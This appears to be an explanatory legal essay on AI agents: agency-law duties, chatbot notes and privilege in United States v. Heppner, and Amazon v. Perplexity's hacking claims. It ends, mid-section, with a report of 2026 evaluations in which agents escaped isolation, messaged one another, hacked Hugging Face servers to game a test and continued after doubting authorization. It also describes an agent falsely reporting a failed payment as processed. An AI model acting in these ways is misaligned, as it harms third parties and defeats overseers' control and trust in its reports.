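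Scholars disagree about whether a company that offers an AI to act for users is the users' legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that it is, and that the company would commit an ordinary breach of loyalty by favouring its own partners. (An airline's booking assistant is different, because it works for the airline and the passenger is a third party.) Christina Lee, whose forthcoming article The Regulatory Review summarises, thinks developers fall outside the existing categories. She calls them "shadow principals" because they steer the AI agent from behind the scenes, while courts have no clear basis for making them owe the user any duty.

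If Lee is right, the kettle buyer may have no claim for disloyalty. Even if she is wrong, the developer can narrow its duties in its terms of service, and hardly anyone will sue over $7. Across a million such purchases, users would lose $7 million.

Complete loyalty to the user would not be a good solution either. Developers put some of their own rules above the user's instructions for safety, and an assistant without such rules, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", might help its user commit fraud. The kettle case is a problem because the developer hid the instruction and profited from it. A regulator could detect this by running the same requests with and without the instruction and comparing the prices paid, but an ordinary user can't.

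### False reports and forgotten limits

An AI agent is not candid when it makes up a report. *Agents Aren't Agents* mentions an assistant that reports "payment processed" when the payment has failed. If the payment was for a supplier's invoice, the user assumes the bill is paid and later owes a late fee. A human bookkeeper who did this would have been lying or careless, and most bookkeepers would check before saying a bill was paid.

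A false report is also worse for the principal because the law can treat a principal as knowing what its legal agent knows. This is reasonable with people, since a legal agent has a duty to pass on important facts and usually does. But in the invoice example, the bank's error message was in the model's context window. If a court treated the AI agent as a legal agent, it might conclude that the user knew the payment had failed, even though the AI agent had told the user it went through. The software would be safer if it showed the user the bank's own confirmation, which the model does not write.

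An agent must remember an instruction to obey it. Suppose a user tells an AI agent on Monday never to spend more than $200 without asking. By Thursday, the software has summarised the long session and left out the limit, and the agent buys a $900 monitor. A human who forgot the limit could not reasonably have believed the purchase was allowed, and so would have lacked actual authority. Asking what the model reasonably believed makes little sense, because nothing in its context window mentioned a limit. The seller saw a logged-in account and a saved card. Like Edison's singers, it could not have known about a private restriction, so the user will probably have to pay.

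Other rules of agency also rely on the agent's memory. Under a provision in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, a principal's permanent loss of mental capacity ends the legal agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of the loss. An AI agent could receive that notice in one session and keep buying in the next.

### An agent with no money

An AI agent has no assets, so it cannot reimburse its principal for overspending, as a human legal agent might have to. The owner of the $900 monitor can return it or seek compensation from the developer, whose terms may cap damages and require arbitration.

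Personal liability also gives a human legal agent a reason to refuse bad instructions. An estate agent who follows a homeowner's instruction to describe a house with a cracked wall as well maintained could lose their licence, and the buyers could sue them personally. In a comparison in *Agents Aren't Agents*, a model with safety rules refuses the same instruction, but a model without them writes the false description. This is an illustration that the paper did not test, but it does show that the refusal has to come from the developer's design, because the model faces no penalty.

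The paper concludes that the provider should be liable for everything its AI agent does, as if the provider had acted itself. It also warns that a company that expects lawsuits may discard its logs or divide a system among several firms so that nobody can trace the fault. A liability rule therefore needs to be combined with a requirement that providers keep records.

### Agency law as a design guide

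Agency law can still be useful to engineers. Courts have long experience with what goes wrong when one party acts for another, and many of these problems also arise with AI agents. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) propose treating agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They would not apply its rules directly to software or try to manage an AI agent with incentives and penalties.

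To limit an agent's authority, they rely largely on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. An AI agent can order a thousand pizzas only if the restaurant's system accepts such an order. A bank could enforce the $200 limit by declining larger payments, whether or not the model retained the limit. This is arguably stronger than a human agent's promise to obey. It works less well for the kettle, because $49 is within any sensible limit and the disloyalty is in the choice of shop.

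Desai and Riedl would use training to make AI agents loyal. Developers already train models to avoid harmful outputs, but existing methods leave out conflicts of interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) had similarly criticized computer science for neglecting loyalty and the outsiders who deal with an AI agent. Such training might stop a model from drifting away from its user's interests, but it is unlikely to help when the developer itself wants a commission on what the agent buys. A rule requiring the agent to disclose commissions before it buys would address that conflict more directly.

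To promote candour, they suggest that an AI agent explain its plan before acting and its reasons afterwards. The plan is probably more useful, because the user can reject a $49 kettle before paying for it. The later explanation comes from the same model and may be as unreliable as the report about the payment, so it needs checking against records that other software keeps.

Kolt (2026) also finds agency law better at identifying problems than at solving them. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents that make hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and scale. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026 follows the design approach. According to The Regulatory Review, the bill would require a consumer's authorisation to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, and the AI agent to keep records of its actions.

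The word "agent" can mislead. A remark about a lawyer's agent in *United States v. Heppner* and the finding in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that a shopping assistant is a tool suggest that judges have not used the word consistently for AI. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that consumers may mistake an AI agent for a legal agent, bound to be loyal and answerable for its mistakes. Someone who believes that about a shopping agent is less likely to compare prices elsewhere.

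## Chatbot notes and legal privilege in United States v. Heppner

The remark about a lawyer's agent in *United States v. Heppner* comes from a dispute over evidence. Bradley Heppner, an American executive facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's AI assistant Claude to prepare notes for his defence, and prosecutors wanted to read them. The judge had to decide whether typing a secret into an AI assistant counts as telling an outsider. Nobody claimed that Claude had made a mistake or harmed anyone.

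### Privilege, work product and the Kovel rule

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The privilege lets clients speak frankly, but it also keeps evidence from the court, so judges interpret it narrowly. A client who repeats the conversation to an outsider usually loses the privilege.

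Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit, such as interview notes and draft arguments. An opponent can sometimes overcome the protection by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get its equivalent elsewhere. But sharing the material is less likely to end work-product protection than sharing a privileged communication is to end privilege. A party who shows the notes to a friend keeps the protection unless the friend is likely to pass them to the other side.

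The Kovel rule, named after a 1961 appeals court decision, extends the privilege to people who help a lawyer. In that case, an accountant made a client's financial records usable for the lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026) gives three conditions: the lawyer employs the helper, the communication is confidential, and the helper's role is to make a complex subject clear enough for the lawyer to give advice. Interpreters can also qualify, so the rule doesn't seem to require the helper to have a licence.

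### Heppner's 31 documents

Prosecutors accused Heppner of defrauding investors in a public company, GWG Holdings, of more than $150 million. In 2025, after receiving a subpoena and learning he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on what he might argue about the facts and the law. His lawyers had not suggested this, but some of what he typed had come from them, and he later gave them the reports. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home that November.

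In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that prosecutors could read Heppner's chatbot notes. He ruled orally on February 10 and gave his reasons a week later. The first reason was that Claude is not a lawyer, which in his view was enough to defeat attorney-client privilege. Some commentators had compared typing into Claude to using an online word processor, which would make it irrelevant whether Claude is a lawyer. Rakoff replied that using a word processor is not privileged in itself either. He added that every recognised privilege requires a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and is "subject to discipline", so Claude's lack of a licence counted against Heppner.

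The second reason was confidentiality. Under the privacy policy that Claude's users accept, Anthropic collected what they typed and what Claude answered, used both to train Claude, and could disclose data to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. On the same reasoning, even the information from his lawyers lost its privilege once he typed it in. (The government did not need Anthropic's copy, because the FBI had found Heppner's own. The policy mattered only for what he could expect.)

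Rakoff found the question of purpose closer. Since no lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, the answer depended on whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and it had answered that it was not a lawyer and recommended finding one. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because Claude's answer to prosecutors is poor evidence of what Heppner wanted months earlier, and an assistant can write such a disclaimer and still analyse the legal problem.

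Work-product protection also failed. Rakoff thought it exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had neither written the notes nor asked for them. They conceded that the notes had not reflected their strategy when Heppner wrote them but had affected it later. Rakoff openly disagreed with an earlier decision from his own district, *Shih v. Petal Card*, which had extended the protection to material a client prepared without a lawyer's direction.

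### Claude as a lawyer's helper

Rakoff wrote that if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like "a highly trained professional who may act as a lawyer's agent", and he cited *Kovel*. The remark was not part of the ruling, and he hedged it heavily. General agency law requires a legal agent to be a person, so the remark is best read as about which helpers a client can safely confide in. Rakoff also used the word "agent" for Heppner, who had not been acting as his lawyers' agent when he wrote to Claude.

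The remark is hard to reconcile with his first reason, because if no trusting human relationship with Claude is possible, a lawyer's instruction doesn't create one. The two are consistent if the relevant relationship is between client and lawyer, and Claude only serves it. But then Claude's role is much like a word processor's, which is close to the comparison he had rejected.

A lawyer's direction would also not affect the second reason, because Anthropic's privacy policy would be the same whoever told Heppner to log in. Bloomberg Law treats it as an open question whether a closed system for businesses would be confidential enough. It is also unclear what counts as direction. A court might want a documented workflow, or prompts that the lawyer wrote.

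### ChatGPT as a tool in Warner v. Gilbarco

In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer. Gilbarco asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan to make her hand over all documents about her use of AI in the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused on the same day that Rakoff gave his oral ruling. Patti thought that the request came too late and that the material had little or no relevance. He also held that work-product protection would apply, because the federal rule for civil cases covers what a party prepares, with or without a lawyer.

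Gilbarco argued that Warner had waived work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that a waiver requires disclosure to an adversary, or disclosure in a way likely to put the material in an adversary's hands. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background". He agreed with Warner that Gilbarco's theory would end work-product protection for nearly everything people now write with software.

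Patti hardly needed the comparison with a tool, because Warner would have kept the protection even if she had shown her notes to a human friend who was unlikely to give them to Gilbarco. The administrators in the background matter more, because they might be able to read the notes and pass them on. A commentary on the legal news site Above the Law similarly criticizes Patti for not considering whether the provider kept Warner's material and used it for training.

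The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Warner represented herself and Heppner had lawyers. Warner's notes were therefore an advocate's notes, while Heppner's did not record his lawyers' thinking. The remaining disagreement is over whether the law should protect a client's own preparation when the client has a lawyer.

### Rulings since February

Several courts have since followed Patti on work product. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado protected the preparation that a man without a lawyer had done with AI. She noted that nearly all electronic communication passes through other companies' systems, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account has given up all privacy. She thought the case for privacy might be even stronger for chatbots, because they are built to engage people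 and invite confidences. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's ruling by treating the AI as a conversation partner. So being conversational can make an assistant look more like an outsider, or make its user's expectation of privacy look more reasonable.

In June, a state judge in New York Supreme Court, Nassau County's *Assini v Hayward* (2026) found *Morgan* persuasive and quashed a subpoena that would have made OpenAI produce another self-represented man's prompts. A Texas ruling of the day before, *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, goes further because the ChatGPT user was a principal of a company that had lawyers. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) explains that the Texas rule, like the federal civil one, covers a party's own preparation. The judge read the chats privately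 and protected most of them, according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*

*Tate* is a non-final entry in the court's minutes, as The Texas Lawbook points out, and the other decisions also come from trial courts. No federal appeals court had addressed the issue when Spencer Fane surveyed the decisions in July. These rulings also concern work product, so they do little to help a client who claims attorney-client privilege for a chat with an AI assistant.

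### Local files in Airbnb v. Tillman

Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb is suing over trademarks, also has no lawyer. Airbnb had given him confidential documents, including marketing data and an expert's report, under a court's protective order, which limits what a party may do with the other side's documents. Before submitting any of them to an AI tool, he had to certify in writing that he could delete them from it, that unauthorised people could not see them, and that the system was secure.

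Tillman kept the files on his own hard drive and let Codex, OpenAI's AI agent, read them there. He told Airbnb's lawyers that "nothing has been uploaded". *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland of the federal court in Kansas ruled on December 2, 2026, that he had still submitted the files by giving Codex access to them.

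The ruling makes sense because whatever the agent reads goes into the model's context window, usually on the provider's computers, even though the file stays on the drive. The case for treating access alone as enough is less obvious when the agent never opened the files. Wieland had suggested in September that access was enough, but Tillman would also have lost under a narrower test, since he admitted that the program had reviewed the expert's report.

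Wieland barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move it where his AI tools can't access it, by a series of deadlines, the last of which is December 31. He must also pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had written with AI. Either side can still file objections with the district judge.

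### One sentence in four settings

Suppose somebody types "the March invoice is my weak point" into an AI assistant. If the writer has a lawyer but is acting alone, as Heppner was, the assistant is an outsider and the sentence can be used as evidence. If the writer is a self-represented party in Colorado, the assistant is a tool, like a notepad. If a lawyer asked for the note and the provider has promised secrecy, the assistant might count as the lawyer's helper. If the sentence comes from the other side's confidential document, the assistant is an outsider again, even for a self-represented party.

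The legal answers differ because the rules have different purposes, even though the software does the same thing each time. Privilege protects a relationship, so it depends on who or what receives the communication. Work-product protection keeps a party's preparation away from its opponent, so a disclosure matters only if it is likely to help the opponent. A protective order protects the owner of the documents, who never agreed to the provider's terms and may object to any copy outside the case.

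Dominguez Braswell applied two of these rules in one order. She protected Morgan's preparation even though a company stored it. But she barred both sides from putting confidential documents into an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids training on them, limits disclosure and allows deletion, and she made Morgan name any tool he had already used on such documents. Spencer Fane reports that the Texas judge in *Tate* similarly protected chats but ordered the company to disclose which case documents it had shared with ChatGPT.

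### Stored data, provider terms and the missing licence

Stored data has the most practical effect of the features judges have mentioned, because a court can order a provider to produce what it keeps. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, Judge Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found that three safeguards protected them well enough: a limited sample of 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order (Mondaq, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). In December 2026 another federal judge overruled OpenAI's objection and ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in British Columbia, with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

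The provider's terms affect what users can reasonably expect, and providers have their own reasons to interpret them broadly. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI is defending a privacy suit by arguing that its terms tell users it may disclose their prompts to third parties. That argument may protect the company, but a prosecutor could quote it against a user in Heppner's position.

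Better terms cost money, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that her order would rule out most, if not all, of the cheap mainstream tools. Paying more may not be enough either, because users can only promise to delete data they control. Tillman said he had at least a Business-level account, but he told Airbnb he could not certify how the provider's retention and backup systems worked.

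The lack of a licence seems less important to me than it did to Rakoff. An email provider has no licence to practise law and no lawyer's duty of secrecy, but clients who email their lawyers keep the privilege. Canadian Lawyer's *AI, privilege and litigation strategy* (2026) notes that lawyers debated this in the 1990s and courts came to accept that email does not in itself destroy professional secrecy. It adds that AI tools differ because they process the content and may reuse it. A contract can restrict that reuse, and the provider, though not the model, can be made to pay damages for breaking it.

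The licence matters more for a different proposal, a privilege for conversations with an AI assistant when no lawyer is involved. Society gives up evidence to protect legal advice partly because lawyers also have duties to the court and can lose their careers for helping a client commit fraud. An assistant offers no comparable assurance. Treating it as a tool of the client or lawyer avoids this problem, since the privilege still depends on a real lawyer. Heppner's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, proposed that kind of approach in a May article, *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026).

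### How memory increases exposure

The memory features that help an assistant apply corrections also create written records. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, warns that AI speeds up the creation of records, each of which has an owner and a retention period and can be subpoenaed. Suppose a lawyer corrects a draft by telling the assistant never to mention the auditors' emails because they hurt the client. A trainee would remember this, but an assistant with a memory feature may store it as a standing instruction, in plain words and with a date. The best method in Vahdat and Vaezipoor's tests, which rewrote corrections as flat commands, would produce this kind of note.

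A saved note can also disclose a secret by accident. If the assistant brings up the instruction about the emails while the client is drafting a letter to a business partner, the secret may reach an outsider. Separate accounts for each case reduce this risk, and Spencer Fane recommends dedicated accounts for litigation. But they also stop the assistant from applying a useful correction from one case in the next. Training on users' conversations could spread lessons more widely, but Rakoff counted that use of data against confidentiality.

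Deleting everything is risky because courts sometimes need the record. A district judge has held that the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for her to review are part of the basis for her opinions, so the other side is entitled to see them. Nobody had kept a complete set, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). A law firm can instead keep the full log on its own systems and use a provider that is contractually bound to delete its copy.

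## The shopping assistant as a tool in Amazon v. Perplexity

Calling an AI assistant a tool, which helped a ChatGPT user keep her notes from her opponent in *Warner*, helped a developer in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store, Perplexity went ahead anyway, and Amazon sued in November 2025. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the court that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the customer using it is the one who enters Amazon's computers.

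### The law against hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from the mid-1980s. A 1984 House committee report called the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military supercomputer and nearly starts a nuclear war, a realistic picture of what home computers could do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that the same report compared computer intrusion to breaking and entering.

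The provision in this case punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization or beyond the access they have. Practically every computer on the internet counts as protected. The Act is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year.

Access and authorization are separate conditions. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court said access means entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder or database. It compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. The Ninth Circuit added in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that a public web page has no gate. Amazon's claim concerned customers' accounts, which have a gate because they require a password. Amazon had authorized the customers to enter, so the dispute was about whether Perplexity had entered too.

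### How the assistant shops

Suppose a user asks Comet to buy paper towels on Amazon. The assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it to Perplexity's servers. AI software there works out the next step, such as clicking on a product, and sends back an instruction. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser on the user's computer, and the browser contacts Amazon. Amazon returns a new page, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

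Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's directly. According to EFF, the user's password also stays on the user's computer. But Perplexity's servers receive pictures of pages from the user's account and supply the instructions for navigating the store.

Browsers normally send each website a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the assistant and let Amazon block it. Amazon alleged that it could not tell Comet's activity from a human customer's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026). The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

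### The March injunction

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is pending. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close. Her order found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Amazon's losses were well above $5,000 because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

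Judge Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' permission, it had promotional messages sent to their friends inside Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable. On that reasoning, a customer cannot let Perplexity into Amazon's computers once Amazon has told Perplexity to stay out.

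*When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* criticised Chesney's order for not asking whether an AI agent should be treated like a browser or like a human assistant. The judges took up that question when they heard the appeal in June. Stockopedia reports that Judge Eric Tung said "much of this case turns on the proper analogy" and suggested that one way to see the facts is that the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity goes in.

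### Whose tool it is

The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. Smith read that word to cover people and companies but not software, so the assistant itself cannot break this law. At the hearing, one judge had asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. The court did not need to answer, though the question is harder to avoid when AI agents break into systems during tests without being told to.

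Calling the assistant a tool does not decide the case, because companies use tools too. Perplexity would have broken the law if it had used the assistant to enter Amazon's computers without authorization. Smith concluded that Perplexity probably had not entered them, because the user had entered with the assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, "by themselves", amount to entry. This conclusion depends less on the word "tool" than on the user's browser being the only part of the system in contact with Amazon.

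Smith admitted that neither main precedent was a perfect match. The court in *Power Ventures* discussed authorization at length but simply assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial court decision, a browser extension recorded the data that Facebook sent to users during normal browsing and passed it to BrandTotal. The judge found no access to Facebook's servers. Comet's assistant does more than record data, since it actively navigates the store.

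The distinction from *Power Ventures* is fairly weak. A court that assumes a company accessed a computer and then holds it liable has in effect treated the company's conduct as access, and Smith conceded that the 2016 opinion implied this. The better distinction is that Power was running its own promotional campaign, whereas Comet's users were doing their own shopping.

The rule of lenity also favoured Perplexity. Under it, courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability, so that people have fair warning of what is a crime. The rule applied to Amazon's civil lawsuit because the CFAA's words have the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. Smith also worried that if Perplexity was accessing Amazon illegally, customers who asked it to shop there might be guilty of helping.

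California's own computer crime law is broader, because it also covers anyone who knowingly causes a computer to be accessed without permission. Smith reached the same result, again reasoning that the user was the one accessing Amazon. This is probably the least persuasive part of the opinion, because an instruction from Perplexity's servers to click on a product seems to cause input to Amazon's computers, even if the user also causes it.

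Smith stressed that the court was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The decision covers only access under these two laws, on the facts so far. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does, and whether a developer with more control over its assistant would count as accessing the site. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court also did not need to decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon's losses qualified. The case continues in the trial court.

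Amazon asked for a rehearing before 11 judges. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard in reviewing Chesney's order, and that such a ruling should not "occupy the field" when there is so little case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

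### Ordering paper towels

Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a saved address and card number at checkout. The tool analogy depends on the user being in control. It fits autofill well because the user has opened the page, supplied the details and can read the form before paying. It fits less well when an assistant makes choices the user never sees.

In its request for a rehearing, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon gives the example of a user who says only "order paper towels". Perplexity's "reasoning layer" then picks Amazon, and the assistant uses the stored login and clicks through the account. Amazon concludes that the user "never chose to visit the Amazon store" and that Perplexity made all the decisions.

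This is Amazon's best argument, and the opinion does not really answer it, because it describes the system as starting with a user who sends the assistant to Amazon. One could reply that the user chose to let the software pick a shop and had saved an Amazon login in the browser, which makes it reasonable to say that the user agreed to the visit. But letting the software pick a shop is more like sending a person on an errand than using a tool.

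Suppose next that the assistant misreads the page and buys 48 rolls of paper towels for $60 instead of 4 for $6. The user did not direct this and may not have been watching. As with the $900 monitor, the seller can probably hold the user to the order, though the user can return the towels. The Ninth Circuit's decision does not settle whether Perplexity owes the user anything for the trouble.

Perplexity can discover such mistakes much more easily than the user can. If the assistant misreads one order in 200, someone who orders once a week will see a mistake about every four years. A company whose assistant places a million orders a month could find 5,000 mistakes in that month's records. The user also has little chance of preventing the next mistake, because the assistant may not retain a correction and may confidently report that it bought the right thing even when it didn't. If the software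 paused before payment and displayed Amazon's own checkout page, the user would regain much of the control that the tool comparison assumes.

The tool analogy is weakest when the assistant breaks a site rule that the user never saw. According to Amazon, its terms require AI agents to identify themselves. Few shoppers know what a user-agent string is, and Perplexity decides what Comet's string contains. Amazon sent its objections to Perplexity, which could have made the assistant identify itself or avoid the store. A user who learned of the rule could only stop using the assistant on Amazon.

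Yet if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user may also be the one who breaks its terms. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomed the ruling as better than the one it replaced. But in comments published with the article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asked whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Criminal liability seems unlikely, since courts have been reluctant to treat breaching a website's written policy as hacking. Amazon could still close the user's account or sue for breach of contract, although suing customers would be bad for business.

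Amazon may therefore prefer another claim against Perplexity. Ropes & Gray suggest breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone else's property. They note that hiQ won its argument about hacking but still lost to LinkedIn. A trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. In a claim under California law, AB 316 would also stop Perplexity from blaming the assistant's autonomy.

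### If the browser ran on Perplexity's servers

Suppose Perplexity moved the browser to its own servers so the assistant could keep working after the user closed the laptop. The user would type the same request and receive the same towels, but Perplexity's computers would now log in to Amazon, and the case would look more like *Power Ventures*. Ropes & Gray warn that the result may differ for an agent that contacts a site's servers directly. A developer's liability for hacking could depend on a design choice that users might not notice.

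This makes some sense under the CFAA, which is about entering computers, so a court applying it has reason to ask which machine made contact. The local design also gives users some control, because their passwords stay with them and they can close the browser. But it doesn't make the assistant better at reading a page or following a site's rules. A court deciding a negligence claim would want to know who could have prevented the mistake, and the browser's location would do little to answer that. A company could also keep the browser on users' computers for legal protection while making every decision on its own servers.

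Courts do not always attribute an act to the owner of the machine that performed it. Goldman compares *Cablevision*, in which a company recorded television programmes for customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers had made the copies, because they had pressed the button. The facts of *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) are less clear, but Goldman thinks that ticket brokers ran RMG's software themselves, while RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster still won against RMG. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users, and to treat the provider as the one who acts once it crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line".

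Perplexity's supporters offered the court two theories, and only one depends on where the browser runs. EFF, joined by Mozilla and others, argued that users are the ones accessing Amazon, because only the browser on their computers contacts its servers. Smith quoted EFF's description of the system as the clearest available. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute went further in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), arguing that a service "stands in the user's shoes" if it opens only what the user may open, at the user's request and with the user's consent. They wrote that such a service does not act at all for the purposes of the CFAA.

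The ACLU's theory would also protect an assistant running on Perplexity's servers, so it matches the user's experience better than EFF's does. The theory is harder to reconcile with *Power Ventures*, where the users had also consented, and the Ninth Circuit did not adopt it.

### Who may shut out an assistant

Amazon had commercial reasons to keep Comet out. It argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, which would make shopping on Amazon worse, and that Comet created security risks. It also said AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent advertising views before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Jones Day reports that Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling.

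Smith found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Its complaint about a worse shopping experience was abstract, and the security expert's examples included only one shopping site, which was not Amazon's. The concern is still not unreasonable, because a shop that cannot tell software from customers will find it harder to work out why an order went wrong.

EFF was more concerned about what other websites would do with the power Amazon wanted. If a website's objection could make it a hacking offence to use a browser feature, websites could forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind people use. In 2020 Facebook threatened the makers of Friendly, a small browser that changed how Facebook's site looked. Companies have also used the CFAA against price comparison services for about two decades.

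In its brief, the ACLU raised similar fears for journalists and researchers, who often collect data from websites automatically. It cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had been stopped, delayed or redirected. Over half of those interviewed said they feared X would sue them. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the decision as a win for independent journalism and research.

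The decision helps researchers who build a browser extension for volunteers to install more than it helps a journalist who runs a data-collecting program on a laptop. The researchers are in a position like Perplexity's and can argue that it is the volunteers who access the site. The journalist is the user, and so gains nothing from a ruling that the user is responsible for access. The journalist would have to rely on *hiQ* and *Van Buren* instead.

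Requiring AI agents to identify themselves would deal with Amazon's complaint about disguise and keep shoppers from breaking a rule they had never seen. But a website that can recognise a competitor's assistant can also block it, so the requirement would give Amazon much of what it failed to get from the Ninth Circuit unless the law also limited the grounds for blocking.

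## Break-ins by AI agents that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into real organisations' computers during security tests. Nobody had asked them to, whereas Perplexity's customers had asked its assistant to shop for them. The Ninth Circuit's view that an assistant is a tool, and that its user is the one who enters, helps little here because the people who started these agents had pointed them at practice targets.

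### What happened in the tests

Developers test whether a new model can break into computers so that they know what safeguards it needs. In a common test, the capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to get into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Testers usually switch off some safeguards first to measure everything the model can do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case, which involved OpenAI agents taking such a test in July. The company had cut them off from the internet and intended each to work alone. They got around both limits, left messages for one another on an internal system, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs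 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

The agents were mostly looking for ways to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer. They wrongly expected the scoring software to check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain. One agent's written reasoning called the attack "arguably unauthorized". Another had a similar doubt and paused, then continued when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. OpenAI judged the conduct misaligned with the assigned tasks and called the incident a warning shot.

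Anthropic then searched its own records. On July 30, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had told its Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that supplied the tests.

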